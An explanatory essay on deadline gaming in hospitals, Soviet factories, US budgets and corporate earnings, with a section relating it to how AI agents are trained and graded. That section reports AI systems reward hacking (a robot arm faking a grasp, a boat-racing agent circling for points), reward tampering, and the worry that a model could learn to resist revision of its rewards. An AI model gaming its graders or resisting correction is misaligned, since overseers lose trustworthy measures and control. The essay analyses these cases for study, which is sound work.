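# Deadline gaming in human institutions and what it teaches about grading AI agents

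## What deadline gaming is

Deadline gaming means improving the result a judge sees at a fixed time in ways that don't increase the work's later value, or that reduce it. It occurs wherever someone inspects work on a known date and rewards what is visible then. Economists and historians have described it in factories, companies, schools and hospitals. AI developers may face a version of it when they grade AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and running code.

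English hospitals provided a clear case of deadline gaming in 2003. The government wanted accident and emergency (A&E) departments to deal with 90 per cent of patients within four hours, and it told hospitals in advance that it would measure them for one week, starting on 24 March. The British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, then surveyed A&E consultants. Laurance (2003), in *Hospitals hit waiting target*, reports that 55 per cent of the surveyed departments met the target in the week before the check, 85 per cent during it and 63 per cent in the week after. About three quarters of the improvement was lost within a week of the check ending.

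*Hospitals take short term measures to meet targets* (Mayor, 2003) describes how departments met the target, based on the first 100 replies. Of the consultants, 56 per cent reported temporary agency staff, 25 per cent reported double or extended shifts, and 14 per cent said their hospitals had cancelled routine surgery to free beds. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because they come from about half of the country's departments, through a union that disliked the target. Sources also differ on the figure for the week after, which is 65 per cent in HSJ (2003), a magazine for health managers, and 63 per cent in Laurance.

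The deadline score and lasting value diverged that week. The deadline score is what the judge measures at the deadline, here the share of patients dealt with inside four hours. Lasting value is what the work turns out to be worth after the deadline, here how quickly and how well a department treats people once nobody is measuring it. The 90 per cent line was a threshold, a level of the score at which the reward jumps. Bevan and Hood (2006) point out in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in the English health service, that managers just below a threshold strain to reach it, while managers well above it have a reason to let performance slip.

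### Three forms

Pull-forward moves output, sales or credit from the next period into this one. A firm that persuades a customer to take January's order in December raises its December sales by lowering January's. The hospitals did much the same with capacity when they cancelled operations to free beds during the check week, since they still had to fit those operations into a later week. Storming, the Soviet practice of working frantically at the end of a plan period, similarly took output from the following month.

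A second form is narrowing the work to what the judge measures. Bevan and Hood describe a large hospital that met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, and that figure is probably too low.

Cosmetic work passes the check but is missing, hollow or fragile in places the check does not cover. Another health service target gave hospitals 12 hours to move an emergency patient from a trolley to a bed. Some hospitals put the trolleys in hallways and called them beds. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising AI behaviour, retells a similar case. Researchers were training a robot arm to grasp objects, and people judged its attempts from video taken at a single angle. The arm learned to place its claw between the camera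 and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues for depth.

### Where the borders run

An honest last-minute rush can produce the same spike in the score. Munro, Mason and Nicholl, in *Effectiveness of measures to reduce emergency department waiting times*, asked every English emergency department what it had changed for the monitoring week. Of the 111 that replied, 32 per cent had changed nothing. The most common change was extra hours for senior doctors, at 39 per cent, and the best predictor of improvement was the number of measures a department had taken. The extra hours look like an honest rush, because a patient who waited three hours when it might have been six still had the benefit after 31 March. They did, however, mislead a government trying to infer a year's performance from one week. The cancelled operations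 were deadline gaming, because they left other patients worse off later. Double shifts are harder to classify, because it depends on how the tired staff worked the week after.

Fraud falsifies the record. In a third of ambulance trusts, inspectors found evidence that staff had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. Holmstrom and Milgrom, economists whose model comes up below, mention a South Carolina teacher who gave students test answers in 1989 to improve a performance rating. By contrast, some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Every recorded time there could have been accurate, since the clock started at the door. Bevan and Hood count both the altered times and the queue of ambulances as gaming, and both fit a literal reading of the definition. The difference matters in practice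 because comparing the record with the facts will reveal the altered times but not the queue.

Goodhart's law is broader. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about Britain's attempts to control inflation through money-supply targets, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody leans on it for control. The popular version is that a measure used as a target stops measuring well. The A&E target shows the effect over years as well as over one week: official figures for 2004/05 had 96 per cent of patients through in four hours, while only 77 per cent of patients in an independent survey reported that experience. (Patients had reported 69 per cent two years earlier, so part of the improvement was genuine.)

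Deadline gaming is one form of Goodhart's law, and other forms need no deadline. Another English target was for patients to get an appointment with a family doctor within 48 hours, and in many areas this meant that nobody could book more than 48 hours ahead. This made the measure equally unreliable every day, so a judge who waited another month would learn nothing new. Waiting does expose deadline gaming, such as a delayed eye appointment or a hallway bed.

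The same test shows which cases of reward hacking are also deadline gaming. Reward hacking is when an AI system scores well by a route its designers did not intend. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an AI agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. This is reward hacking but not deadline gaming, because the failure is visible from the first lap and remedies that rely on waiting would not help. The robot claw is both, since anyone who later needed the object moved would find that the arm had never held it. AI's counterpart to fraud is reward tampering, in which a model rewrites the code that computes its reward, much as an employee might hack the payroll. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) separates this from ordinary specification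 gaming, which it likens to teaching to the test.

### Why stronger pay can make the work worse

The usual explanation for deadline gaming comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In earlier models, the worker supplied only effort, and tying more pay to results produced more of it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the job has several parts, only some of which the employer can measure, and the worker divides a single supply of attention among them. The wage is αx + β, where α is the strength of the incentive, x is the measured result and β is a fixed sum.

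Their main illustration is a homeowner who hires a builder. Finishing on time is easy to measure, but courtesy, attention to detail and good advice are not. Suppose that a job done with no care is worthless even if it is finished on time. If α, the bonus rate for punctuality, is even slightly above zero, the builder earns more by moving an hour from care to speed, without working any more. The builder therefore moves every hour, and the homeowner gets a worthless job on time. If α is zero, the builder has no reason to prefer either kind of work and will follow the homeowner's wishes. The best contract therefore pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder does not mind risk.

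Much of Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument depends on the assumption that people take some pleasure in work and will do a certain amount without any incentive. Otherwise, a fixed wage would buy no work. As suggestive evidence, they note that completion bonuses are rare in home remodelling, where delays are common and miserable, but usual in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality. They acknowledge that the bonuses may instead be rare in remodelling because homeowners keep changing the design, which would void the bonus clause anyway.

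The builder is an extreme case. For a job with one measured task (1) and one unmeasured task (2), the best strength of incentive is

α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more of each task is worth to the employer. C₁₂ measures how much harder work on one task makes work on the other, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task gets harder as the worker does more of it. The denominator includes the worker's dislike of risk (r) and the noise in the measurement (σ²). The main result comes from the numerator. When the tasks compete for attention, C₁₂ is positive, and the employer should reduce the incentive by an amount proportional to the value of the unmeasured task, sometimes to zero or below. If work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and stronger incentive pay is a good idea.

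How strong incentives should be depends on who owns the asset. When the unmeasured part of a job is the condition of a machine or a shop's reputation, an employee who will not bear the later loss should have weak incentives for output. A contractor who owns the asset can have strong ones, because the contractor bears the loss from neglect. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of fast-food chains, where franchisees keep at least 90 per cent of sales while managers of company-owned branches typically get no explicit incentive pay.

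In a made-up example, a worker has 10 hours to divide between polish, which is visible at the deadline, and sound work, which mostly becomes visible later.

| | Deadline score | Lasting value |
|---|---|---|
| One hour of finish | 3 | 1 |
| One hour of sound work | 1 | 4 |
| Ten hours of finish | 30 | 10 |
| Ten hours of sound work | 10 | 40 |

If the employer pays on the score alone, the worker spends all 10 hours on finish and yields 30 and 10, where sound work would have yielded 10 and 40. The score triples and three quarters of the lasting value disappears. Now let the employer also pay for lasting value, at a weight w. An hour of finish earns 3 + w and an hour of sound work earns 1 + 4w, so sound work wins once w exceeds two thirds. Below that point the extra pay achieves nothing: at w = 0.5 the worker still earns 3.5 an hour from finish against 3 from sound work. (Real jobs have diminishing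 returns, so the switch would be more gradual.)

In this example, a threshold does less damage than paying for every point. If the employer offers a flat bonus for a score of 20, a worker can reach it with five hours of each kind of work, and one who stops there leaves a lasting value of 25. Paying for lasting value itself is difficult because nobody knows what it is at the deadline.

### Training and grading an AI agent

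Developers build most current agents in two stages. A model first learns from a large amount of text, then practises tasks such as mathematics and coding through reinforcement learning. It attempts a task, a grader returns a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make behaviour that led to high reward more likely. An episode is one attempt, from its start until the reward is set. In a typical coding episode, the agent receives a program with a bug, edits files, runs commands and declares itself done. Hidden tests, which are automatic checks the agent cannot read, then determine the reward. The reward does not depend on whether the repair would have survived the next six months of changes to the program.

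Grading happens again in use, when a customer or an automatic check accepts the finished work. A reward in training changes the model, but a customer's acceptance affects only that piece of work unless the developer feeds the verdict back into training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, using "reward hacking" for what models learn to exploit in training and "specification gaming during deployment" for what they do in use, though that behavior may often begin in training.

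Tests of agents also mostly measure the final result. Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, mapped a range of these tests and found that many record everything the agent does but score only whether it succeeded. A coding agent that passes with a brittle patch nobody could review gets the same score as one that found the fault and repaired it.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts a model of builders and teachers to AI. It treats the agent as if it were maximising a blend, with weight λ on the evaluation's score and 1 − λ on what the designer wants, and proves that for any λ above zero the agent puts too little effort into whatever the evaluation leaves out. In the 10-hour example, an agent maximising this blend still chooses sound work as long as λ is below 0.6. Wang and Huang assume diminishing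 returns, under which there is no such safe range and even a small λ does some harm.

So λ plays the same role as willingness to work unpaid in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. The theorem does not give its value, which has to be measured by comparing how an agent behaves with and without evaluation. The result also does not hold if the evaluation covers every aspect of quality, which Wang and Huang think is possible in formal verification but unrealistic for general AI. They expect coverage to get worse as agents gain tools, because tools interact in pairs and testing budgets seldom grow as fast as the number of pairs. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and 20 make 190. Their argument relies on an assumption about how many of those pairs matter in practice.

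### Why designers want a deadline

Developers fix the reward early partly because keeping an episode open until its lasting value was known would delay learning for months. Some outcomes are also too rare to learn from at all. Dharna and colleagues describe the dungeon game NetHack, which agents win so seldom that they learn nothing if only victory is rewarded. Developers therefore commonly reward the game score along the way. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents responded by staying on the early levels and killing monsters, making no progress towards winning.

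Episodes with a clear end also simplify the theory. The 1995 paper *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* treats each episode as a separate decision problem, so a program that does better on single episodes does better overall.

The other reason for an early deadline is safety, because it limits how far ahead the agent has reason to care. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed a theoretical agent around this idea. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, it maximises reward for the current episode only, and the episode ends when the operator opens the door. Its rewards are settled before its actions can affect the outside world, so gaining power there would earn it nothing. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a milder version that plans only a set number of steps ahead. This agent never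 starts a scheme that would benefit it only after those steps, which makes its actions easier for a human overseer to interpret.

An agent with no stake in what happens after an episode ends has no stake in whether its work holds up afterward. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) models a case where the human cares about a longer period than the agent optimises for. In that model, agents gamble when few rounds remain and play safe when many do. In one simulation, the agent gave up the risky action once the horizon was somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds long.

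Developers can try to prevent deadline gaming by lengthening the episode, or by changing the reward later, once the work has proved good or bad. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, warns about both. A longer episode gives the agent reason to plan further ahead. Routinely revising old rewards could train a model to prevent anyone from ever revising its own, which is a goal with no end date.

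## Soviet factories and the end-of-month rush

Soviet planners gave factories output quotas for each month, quarter and year, and a manager's pay and career depended on meeting them. Many factories relied on storming, which Filtzer (2010) describes in *Labor discipline and the decline of the soviet system* as producing most of a monthly or quarterly plan at the end of the period. Unlike the English hospitals, which had a single check week, Soviet factories faced a deadline every month for some sixty years.

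### How a month went

A month often started slowly because parts and materials had not arrived. A declassified report in CIA files describes a plant where assembly workers had nothing to do for the first two weeks because other sections generally delivered parts only around the middle of the month. They then had to work furiously to meet their quotas.

Filtzer gives several reasons why parts ran late even inside one factory. Piece rates rewarded workers for the number of parts they made, whether or not anyone needed them, so parts piled up that nobody could assemble. Shop managers had their own plans to meet, so they concentrated on whatever was easiest to make and neglected harder items that the finished machine needed. Workers could also lose hours of a shift looking for tools or waiting for someone to adjust a lathe.

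The rush meant heavy overtime, including work on days off. Managers kept extra workers all month so that they would have enough at the end. This hoarding made labour scarce across the economy, and managers had little power over workers they could not replace. Filtzer lists defective goods, incomplete batches and unfinished machines among the results of the rush. Some of these went to other factories, which were then short of usable parts the next month, so storming helped cause the late supplies that brought it on.

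Soviet workers often found a steady pace, even a fast one, much less tiring than stopping and starting. According to an article on Soviet wage reform in the online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG), the rush left workers too exhausted to work at the start of the next month, although raw materials were so short by then that they would have had little to do anyway. The lost days may therefore have reduced output less than they seem to. The damage to machines is harder to determine. In 1928 and 1929 the government tried running factories around the clock and gave up partly because of the wear on equipment. Bursts of overtime presumably did some of the same damage.

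Builders in Chelyabinsk, an industrial city in the Urals, finished more than half of the 1960 housing plan in December, as they had in 1958 and 1959. An even pace would have put about 8 per cent of the work in that month, which is also a bad time to build there. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010), a study of Soviet archives, describes how local leaders accepted 36 blocks of flats in the last days of the year without floors, plaster, water, drains or heating, and some without roofs. Repairs cost 16 million rubles for the housing added in 1958 and 11 million for the housing added in 1959.

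These figures cover one city where the building programme became a public scandal, so they are a poor guide to the typical building site or factory. They also include no defect rate for flats finished earlier in the year, without which we can't tell how much of the bad building was due to the December deadline.

### The bonus at 100 per cent

Soviet bonuses had a sharp threshold at 100 per cent of the plan. Harrison, drawing on the economist Joseph Berliner's 1957 book, reports that missing the monthly quota by one percentage point cost a factory director a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of basic salary, and in individual cases up to 200 per cent. Suppose a director earned 1,000 rubles a month, with a bonus of 300. Output of 60 per cent or 99 per cent of plan would bring in 1,000 rubles, and output of 100 per cent would bring in 1,300. A director at 97 per cent on the 28th therefore had a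 strong reason to find the other 3 per cent somewhere. The rest of the management team shared in the gains, so they had a reason to help. (Listed companies with profits just below zero are in a similar position.)

The threshold in the earlier 10-hour example was low enough to leave the worker time to do the job well. A Soviet factory that had lost two weeks to missing parts had no spare hours, so reaching 100 per cent of its target was likely to reduce quality or the next month's output.

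Soviet émigrés told Berliner that managers rarely took the risk of inventing output altogether, but that they frequently "prolonged" the day or the month by counting output from the next period towards the current plan. This practice, called pull-forward, can get a factory through one bad month if good months follow, but it doesn't work for long if the factory is always short. A factory that can make 95 units a month against a quota of 100 has to borrow 5 units from the second month to meet its first quota. That leaves only 90 units to count in the second month, so it borrows 10 from the third. After six months it owes 30 units, nearly a third of a month's work.

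### The ratchet effect

A manager who could easily beat the quota had a reason not to, because planners tended to raise the next quota after a good result. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Martin Weitzman (1980) modelled it in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*. In the model, a firm with output y and target q earns a bonus of b(y − q), so each extra unit is worth b. The planners then set the next target at

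q + λ(y − q),

plus any increase they had already decided on. Here λ is the share of this year's surplus that planners add to next year's target. (It has no connection with the λ in Wang and Huang's model of AI evaluation.)

One more unit this year earns b now, but it also raises next year's target by λ. The increase fades from later targets only gradually, and the manager loses some bonus every year until it has gone. If the manager discounts future money at a rate r, the extra unit is worth only

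b · r / (r + λ).

Suppose the bonus is 100 rubles a tonne, planners add 40 per cent of any surplus to the next target, and the manager discounts the future at 10 per cent a year. An extra tonne earns the manager 100 rubles this year, but the higher targets that follow reduce his bonus by 40 rubles next year, 24 the year after, about 14 the year after that, and so on. Discounted to today, those losses total 80 rubles, so the extra tonne is worth only 20 rubles to him.

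A manager who cares more about the future holds back more. A manager who expects to change jobs soon might have a discount rate of 100 per cent, at which the extra tonne is worth about 71 rubles. Revising targets more often makes the problem worse. If planners applied the same 40 per cent rule every month, a manager with the original 10 per cent annual discount rate would value the extra tonne at about 2 rubles. The model assumes that planners follow their rule mechanically, but real planners could be less predictable.

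The bonus in Weitzman's model doesn't jump at 100 per cent of plan. Managers who face both a jump and the ratchet should want to report 100 per cent or very slightly more. Harrison found 16 false reports for which the archives give the claimed figure. The lowest claim was 100 per cent of plan and the median was 100.9, even though the state paid generously for exceeding the plan. These managers invented at least part of the figure and could have claimed more. But a small lie is also easier to hide, which could produce the same pattern without any ratchet.

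Managers also hid spare capacity from planners, who would otherwise have made them use it. A cotton farm in Uzbekistan had undeclared fields, which made its yields look better than they were. A textile factory near Vladimir met its plan with equipment it was not supposed to have. These reserves helped managers get through months when supplies failed. Few of these cases reached investigators, perhaps because the method usually worked.

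### Counting unfinished work as finished

Some managers who could not reach the quota falsified their reports. Russians called the invented output *pripiski*, or "add-ons". Harrison used summaries of 59 of the 160 trials that followed a secret July 1946 decree against false reporting. He also used 88 Communist Party investigations, covering 1943 to 1962, in which investigators thought the complaint was justified. Where the records give a figure, the fraud averaged 25 per cent of the plan in the trials and 22 per cent in the party cases.

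Both sets of records cover only people who got caught, and officials probably picked the more serious cases, so they can't show how common false reporting was. Harrison thinks small frauds were very widespread and most went unreported, which fits what the émigrés said.

Tank factory No. 255 in Chelyabinsk reported unfinished work as complete for at least two months running. On 31 August 1943 it reported that it had fulfilled its August plan, but it did not finish the work until 15 September. At the end of September it still had 44 per cent of that month's plan to make. The regional party secretary knew about the shortfall and told the director to make it up by 5 October. On 2 October the factory told Moscow that it had fulfilled 100.3 per cent of the September plan, although it did not finish until 15 October. Meanwhile the minister for the tank industry congratulated the director on winning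 third prize in a national competition between factories. The workers knew they had not earned the prize and started grumbling, which probably helped to expose the scheme.

The dates suggest that the factory's real pace was fairly steady. It made about 56 per cent of the September plan in the second half of September and the other 44 per cent in the first half of October. But it had already counted those October tanks as September output, so it reported no output for the first two weeks of October. Moscow's figures would have shown a factory that did nothing for two weeks and then stormed. Some of the storming in official statistics may therefore reflect false reporting rather than uneven work.

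This kind of fraud needed the buyer's help, because the buyer had to sign for goods that had not arrived. Harrison (2016), in *pripiski (plan fraud)*, compares it to a loan, in which the buyer lends the missing goods to the factory and trusts it to catch up. Buyers usually agreed because they needed the supplier's goodwill and feared worse treatment if they refused. Local party leaders and ministry officials also often helped, since a factory's success counted towards their own. Trials averaged three defendants and party investigations averaged five offenders, but one investigation found 76 officials who knew about the fraud.

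In farming, buyers and sellers could trade goods that did not exist. In November 1960, officials in Ovruch, a district in Ukraine, gave farms receipts for 2,000 tons of potatoes due the following spring and paid them 340 rubles a ton. By spring the potatoes were gone. Under the agreement, the farms then had to pay the retail price of 700 rubles a ton for the undelivered potatoes, so they lost 720,000 rubles. On paper, the farms had met their plan and the procurement office had bought and sold 2,000 tons at the planned margin, but the people in eastern Ukraine who were supposed to get the potatoes went hungry.

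Some methods of meeting targets kept the records accurate but did more harm than lying. The party leader of Riazan, a province near Moscow, promised enormous increases in meat deliveries after the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev launched a campaign to match American meat consumption. The province slaughtered livestock on a huge scale, including horses, and also counted some deliveries twice and others before they had happened. Harrison argues that meeting the target more honestly, by slaughtering still more animals, would eventually have been worse for consumers. The slaughter reduced the meat available in later years, and reporting false deliveries left some animals alive.

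National figures are also hard to trust. A CIA study covering 1960 to 1979 found that Soviet industry officially missed its growth plan in only four of those 20 years, yet output of nine key products fell short of plan more than 46 per cent of the time. The CIA took this as evidence that official figures overstated growth. But part of the gap could have arisen because factories made more of the easy goods and fewer of the important ones, and nine products is a small sample.

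Punishment was usually mild. In four out of five party cases, the offender was moved to another post or received a lighter penalty, such as a reprimand. Prosecution came up in only one case in seven. Harrison found no relationship between the size of the fraud and the penalty. The courts were much harsher in the campaign that followed the 1946 decree. They convicted 242 of the 249 people prosecuted between October 1946 and January 1947, typically sent them to prison, and sentenced four to death. By the following summer there were hardly any new cases.

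The party had reasons to be lenient. Experienced managers were scarce, and punishing one for failing to meet an impossible plan could mean admitting that the plan was wrong. Rare campaigns of severe punishment probably deterred managers less than modest, predictable penalties would have. Harrison cites research on crime that found the certainty of punishment mattered more than its severity.

The state tried to check on its managers more often. *The Fundamental Problem of Command* (Harrison, 2005) describes how the authorities paid out resources in instalments and inspected progress at many intermediate stages, which shortened the time someone could misbehave unnoticed. But once the state had paid for half a project, it had a reason to rescue the rest, however badly things were going. More stages also meant more deadlines to game. As late as 1987 the government was trying another remedy, a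 campaign of state quality inspections.

### Late supplies or the deadline?

Some storming had causes other than deadline gaming. If parts arrive on the 15th, even a manager with no bonus has to do the month's assembly in the second half. Tank Archives (2018), a blog that reproduces wartime documents, gives an example from August 1944. A factory ordered to make 200 tank hulls and 200 turrets had delivered only 120 of each by 1 September, mainly because of a shortage of armour from the metalworks and mass food poisoning in the canteen. The minister extended the August deadline to 5 September and had extra workers flown in, but left September's quota unchanged. Nothing in the account suggests gaming, since the factory openly reported that it had made 60 per cent of its quota. The shortfall still carried over, and the factory had to start September by working on August's tanks.

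Late supplies explain why builders in Chelyabinsk were behind in December. The deadline better explains why local leaders accepted flats without roofs instead of waiting for the builders to add them, particularly as city officials took large illegal bonuses for meeting the housing plan. It also better explains why a factory would report 100.3 per cent with nearly half the month's work still to do.

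In practice the two causes were connected. A factory's suppliers had month-end deadlines too, so parts they rushed out on the 31st would reach their customers early in the next month at best, and some would be faulty. In Harrison's simple model of a manager's choices, the manager meets the quota with some mixture of production and deception. When supplies fail, production falls short, and the bonus gives the manager a reason to hide the gap with more deception.

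But supplies don't explain the timing of false reporting very well. The party's cases peaked during the war, again in 1952, and most dramatically in 1960, when the economy had been growing more steadily than ever before. Harrison attributes the 1960 peak to managers copying one another at a time when Khrushchev's farm targets were impossible to meet and the risk of exposure seemed low.

### The same rush in Washington

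Storming also happens outside planned economies. US government departments generally lose any money they have not committed by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. The economists Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney studied federal contracts from 2004 to 2009 in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (2017). They found that spending in the last week of the fiscal year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. That week therefore took almost 9 per cent of the year's contract spending, compared with about 2 per cent at an even pace.

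Soviet-style shortages can't explain this, because an American department can buy computers or hire contractors in any month. Liebman and Mahoney's explanation is that departments sensibly hold money back in case something urgent comes up, and then spend whatever is left at the end on projects of little value. (Congress often passes budgets months late, which also pushes spending towards September, so some of the spike is probably innocent.)

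The late money also seems to have bought worse projects. Liebman and Mahoney found that large federal computing projects begun in the last week of the fiscal year had between 2.2 and 5.6 times the odds of a lower quality rating, depending on the method of comparison. These ratings cover how a project goes after the money is committed, so they reflect lasting value more closely than the amount spent by 30 September does.

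The Department of Justice has special permission to carry unspent money for computing projects into later years, and its spending on them rose only slightly at the end of the year. The department has the same fiscal calendar as the others and also depends on Congress for its budget, which suggests that the expiry of unspent money causes much of the year-end spike elsewhere. However, it is only one department, and it had too few large year-end projects to show much about quality.

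Tank factory No. 255 also had a carry-over, since it began each month with tanks still to build from the month before. The Department of Justice instead carries over savings, so it begins the year with extra money and has less reason to rush at the end.

Carry-over only works if departments trust Congress to leave their savings alone. According to Chicago Booth's *Simple way to reduce wasteful government spending*, Liebman and Mahoney say Congress should not take the money for other purposes or cut a department's later budgets because it saved. Otherwise a department that saves is in much the same position as a Soviet manager who beats the quota, so departments will probably spend the money instead. Carry-over also gives Congress less control over spending, and officials with no deadline may put off useful projects. Liebman and Mahoney think the benefits are worth those risks.

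## Companies and the quarterly earnings target

Listed companies in the United States have had to report their results every quarter since 1970. Before each report, analysts publish forecasts of earnings per share, and investors treat the average forecast as a target. Missing it by one or two cents can make the share price fall sharply. A chief financial officer (CFO) whose company is slightly short of the target near the end of a quarter is therefore in much the same position as a Soviet director at 97 per cent of plan. The difference is that the threshold comes from investors' reactions rather than from a planner.

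### Finding 2 million dollars

Suppose a firm needs a profit of $20 million this quarter and is heading for $18 million. It has a $5 million order on which it will make $2 million, and accounting rules let it record the sale either this quarter or next. Recording it this quarter closes the gap, and the customer still gets the same goods on the same day at the same price. Changing reported profit through accounting choices, without changing the business, is called accrual management.

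The firm could instead cut $2 million from research. That is real earnings management, which means changing reported profit by changing the business itself.

| $ million | No action | Sale booked early | Research cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100 | 105 | 100 |
| Cost of goods | 60 | 63 | 60 |
| Research | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| Other costs | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Profit this quarter** | **18** | **20** | **20** |
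| Profit next quarter | 18 | 16 | 18 |
| Two quarters together | 36 | 36 | 38 |

The $2 million from the early sale is missing from the next quarter, so if the target is still $20 million, the firm is now $4 million short. If it keeps borrowing sales from later quarters, the gap grows, as it did for the Soviet factory.

The research cut looks better in the accounts than the early sale, because next quarter's profit returns to normal and the two-quarter total rises. If the firm only postpones the research, next quarter's profit falls to $16 million, as with the early sale. But if the firm cancels it, the firm later goes without a product that the research would have led to. If the research was worth $3 million to the firm, cancelling it loses $1 million overall, and neither quarter's accounts will show that loss. A judge who waits three months will therefore catch the early sale but may need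 years to catch the research cut.

### What executives admit to

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives, most of them CFOs, and interviewed 20. Of the surveyed executives at public companies, 78 per cent said their firm would give up some economic value to avoid a bumpy earnings path. The sacrifice would be small for 52 per cent, moderate for 24 per cent and large for 2 per cent.

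The survey also asked what the company might do, within the accounting rules, if it looked likely to miss its target near the end of a quarter.

| Action | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Cut spending such as research, advertising or maintenance | 79.9% |
| Delay a new project, even at a small sacrifice in value | 55.3% |
| Book revenue now instead of next quarter, if either is justified | 40.4% |
| Give customers incentives to buy more this quarter | 39.1% |
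| Draw on reserves set aside earlier | 27.9% |
| Postpone an accounting charge | 21.3% |
| Change accounting assumptions, for example on pensions | 7.9% |

The top line is weaker evidence than it looks, since the question doesn't specify whether the spending was worth anything. A firm that cancels a useless advertising campaign in March benefits its shareholders. The second line is better evidence because its question includes the loss of value, and more than half of respondents still agreed.

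One company described in the interviews did "band aid" maintenance for several years to protect earnings, although refurbishing the plant all at once would have been worth more. Another would sell a patent to meet a target even when it expected to earn more by developing the invention itself.

Executives' preference for real actions over accounting ones is odd, because an accounting choice costs the business little or nothing. One CFO's explanation was that auditors can second-guess a firm's accounting but can't easily challenge ordinary business decisions. The survey was in 2003, soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made executives certify their accounts. Closer scrutiny of the books may have pushed managers towards the more expensive kind of gaming, and clawbacks of bonuses may do the same. But executives may also find it easier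 to admit to cutting a budget than to adjusting the books. In addition, only about one in ten of those approached replied.

Another question tested the threshold more directly. Near the end of the quarter, the company finds a project that returns 16 per cent a year when its money costs 12 per cent, so the project is worth doing. Taking it would lower this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share, and analysts expect $1.90. Executives on average put the chance of taking the project at 80 per cent if the company would still reach exactly $1.90, but at 59 per cent if the 10 cents would cause a miss.

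The chance of taking the project was only 55 per cent for a company already 10 cents short of the target and 52 per cent for one 50 cents short. Graham and colleagues had expected more acceptances in the second case. If only the threshold mattered, a company certain to miss it anyway would have nothing more to lose and should take the project. Executives seem to see both a drop at the target and a continuing penalty below it.

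The executives cited reputation more often than bonuses as a reason to meet targets. In total, 86 per cent said that meeting targets builds credibility with investors and 77 per cent said it helps the management's reputation, while only 40 per cent agreed that it helps employees earn bonuses. One said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." Several explained that investors assume every firm can find an extra cent or two, so they suspect serious problems at a firm that doesn't. An honest firm with an ordinary bad quarter then looks like a failing one. Given how investors react, sacrificing a little value to meet the target may even be the right choice for shareholders, and many CFOs thought it was the lesser evil.

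The ratchet effect also appears here. Several CFOs preferred to beat the target only slightly and "bank" the excess for a later quarter, because a large surprise would lead analysts to raise their expectations. Most of those interviewed hoped that growth would cover the gap left when early sales and other accounting choices reversed. They acknowledged that if business kept getting worse, small adjustments could build up into a large write-off.

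### The missing small losses

Researchers can also look for gaming without asking anyone. In 1997, David Burgstahler and Ilia Dichev sorted companies by annual profit divided by company size and counted how many fell into each narrow band. Without gaming, the counts should change smoothly between bands. Suppose 90 firms fall in the second band below zero, 60 in the band just below zero and 150 in the band just above. A smooth curve would put about 120 firms just below zero, the average of the two neighbouring bands, so about half of the expected small losses are missing.

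Burgstahler and Dichev found this pattern in American companies. They estimated that 30 to 44 per cent of firms that would otherwise have made a small loss had managed their earnings into a profit. Their method can't show which firms did this, or whether they made sales early or cut research. It also picks up honest effort, since a manager who is slightly short of a profit might work harder.

Gibbs, Simcoe and Waguespack (2022), in *Does Earnings Management Matter for Strategy Research?*, tried to separate the effects of effort from those of accounting. They estimated that about 15 per cent of yearly results from American public companies between 1992 and 2018 had moved from loss to profit. For operating cash flow, which accounting choices affect much less, the estimate was about 4 per cent. They concluded that accounting explains most of the shift.

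That conclusion is probably too strong. A manager who works harder or cuts research to bring profit up to zero isn't also aiming for zero cash flow. The two figures differ by things like depreciation and unpaid bills, so these companies would be scattered across the cash-flow bands and add little to the jump at zero. We would therefore expect a small cash-flow jump whether managers raised profit through accounting tricks, extra effort or research cuts.

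A more basic objection is that the researchers' own methods create the jump. The accounting scholars Cindy Durtschi and Peter Easton argued this in 2005 and 2009, and Burgstahler and Chuk (2015) set out to answer them in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?* Part of the objection concerns scaling. Researchers often divide earnings by the share price to compare large and small firms, but investors pay less for firms that lose money. A profit of 1 cent on a $1 share is 1 per cent, while a loss of 1 cent on a 50-cent share is 2 per cent. Dividing by price therefore pushes small losses away from zero and could leave a gap that no manager created. The other part concerns selection. Researchers have to drop firms with missing data, which may remove more of the small losses than of the small profits.

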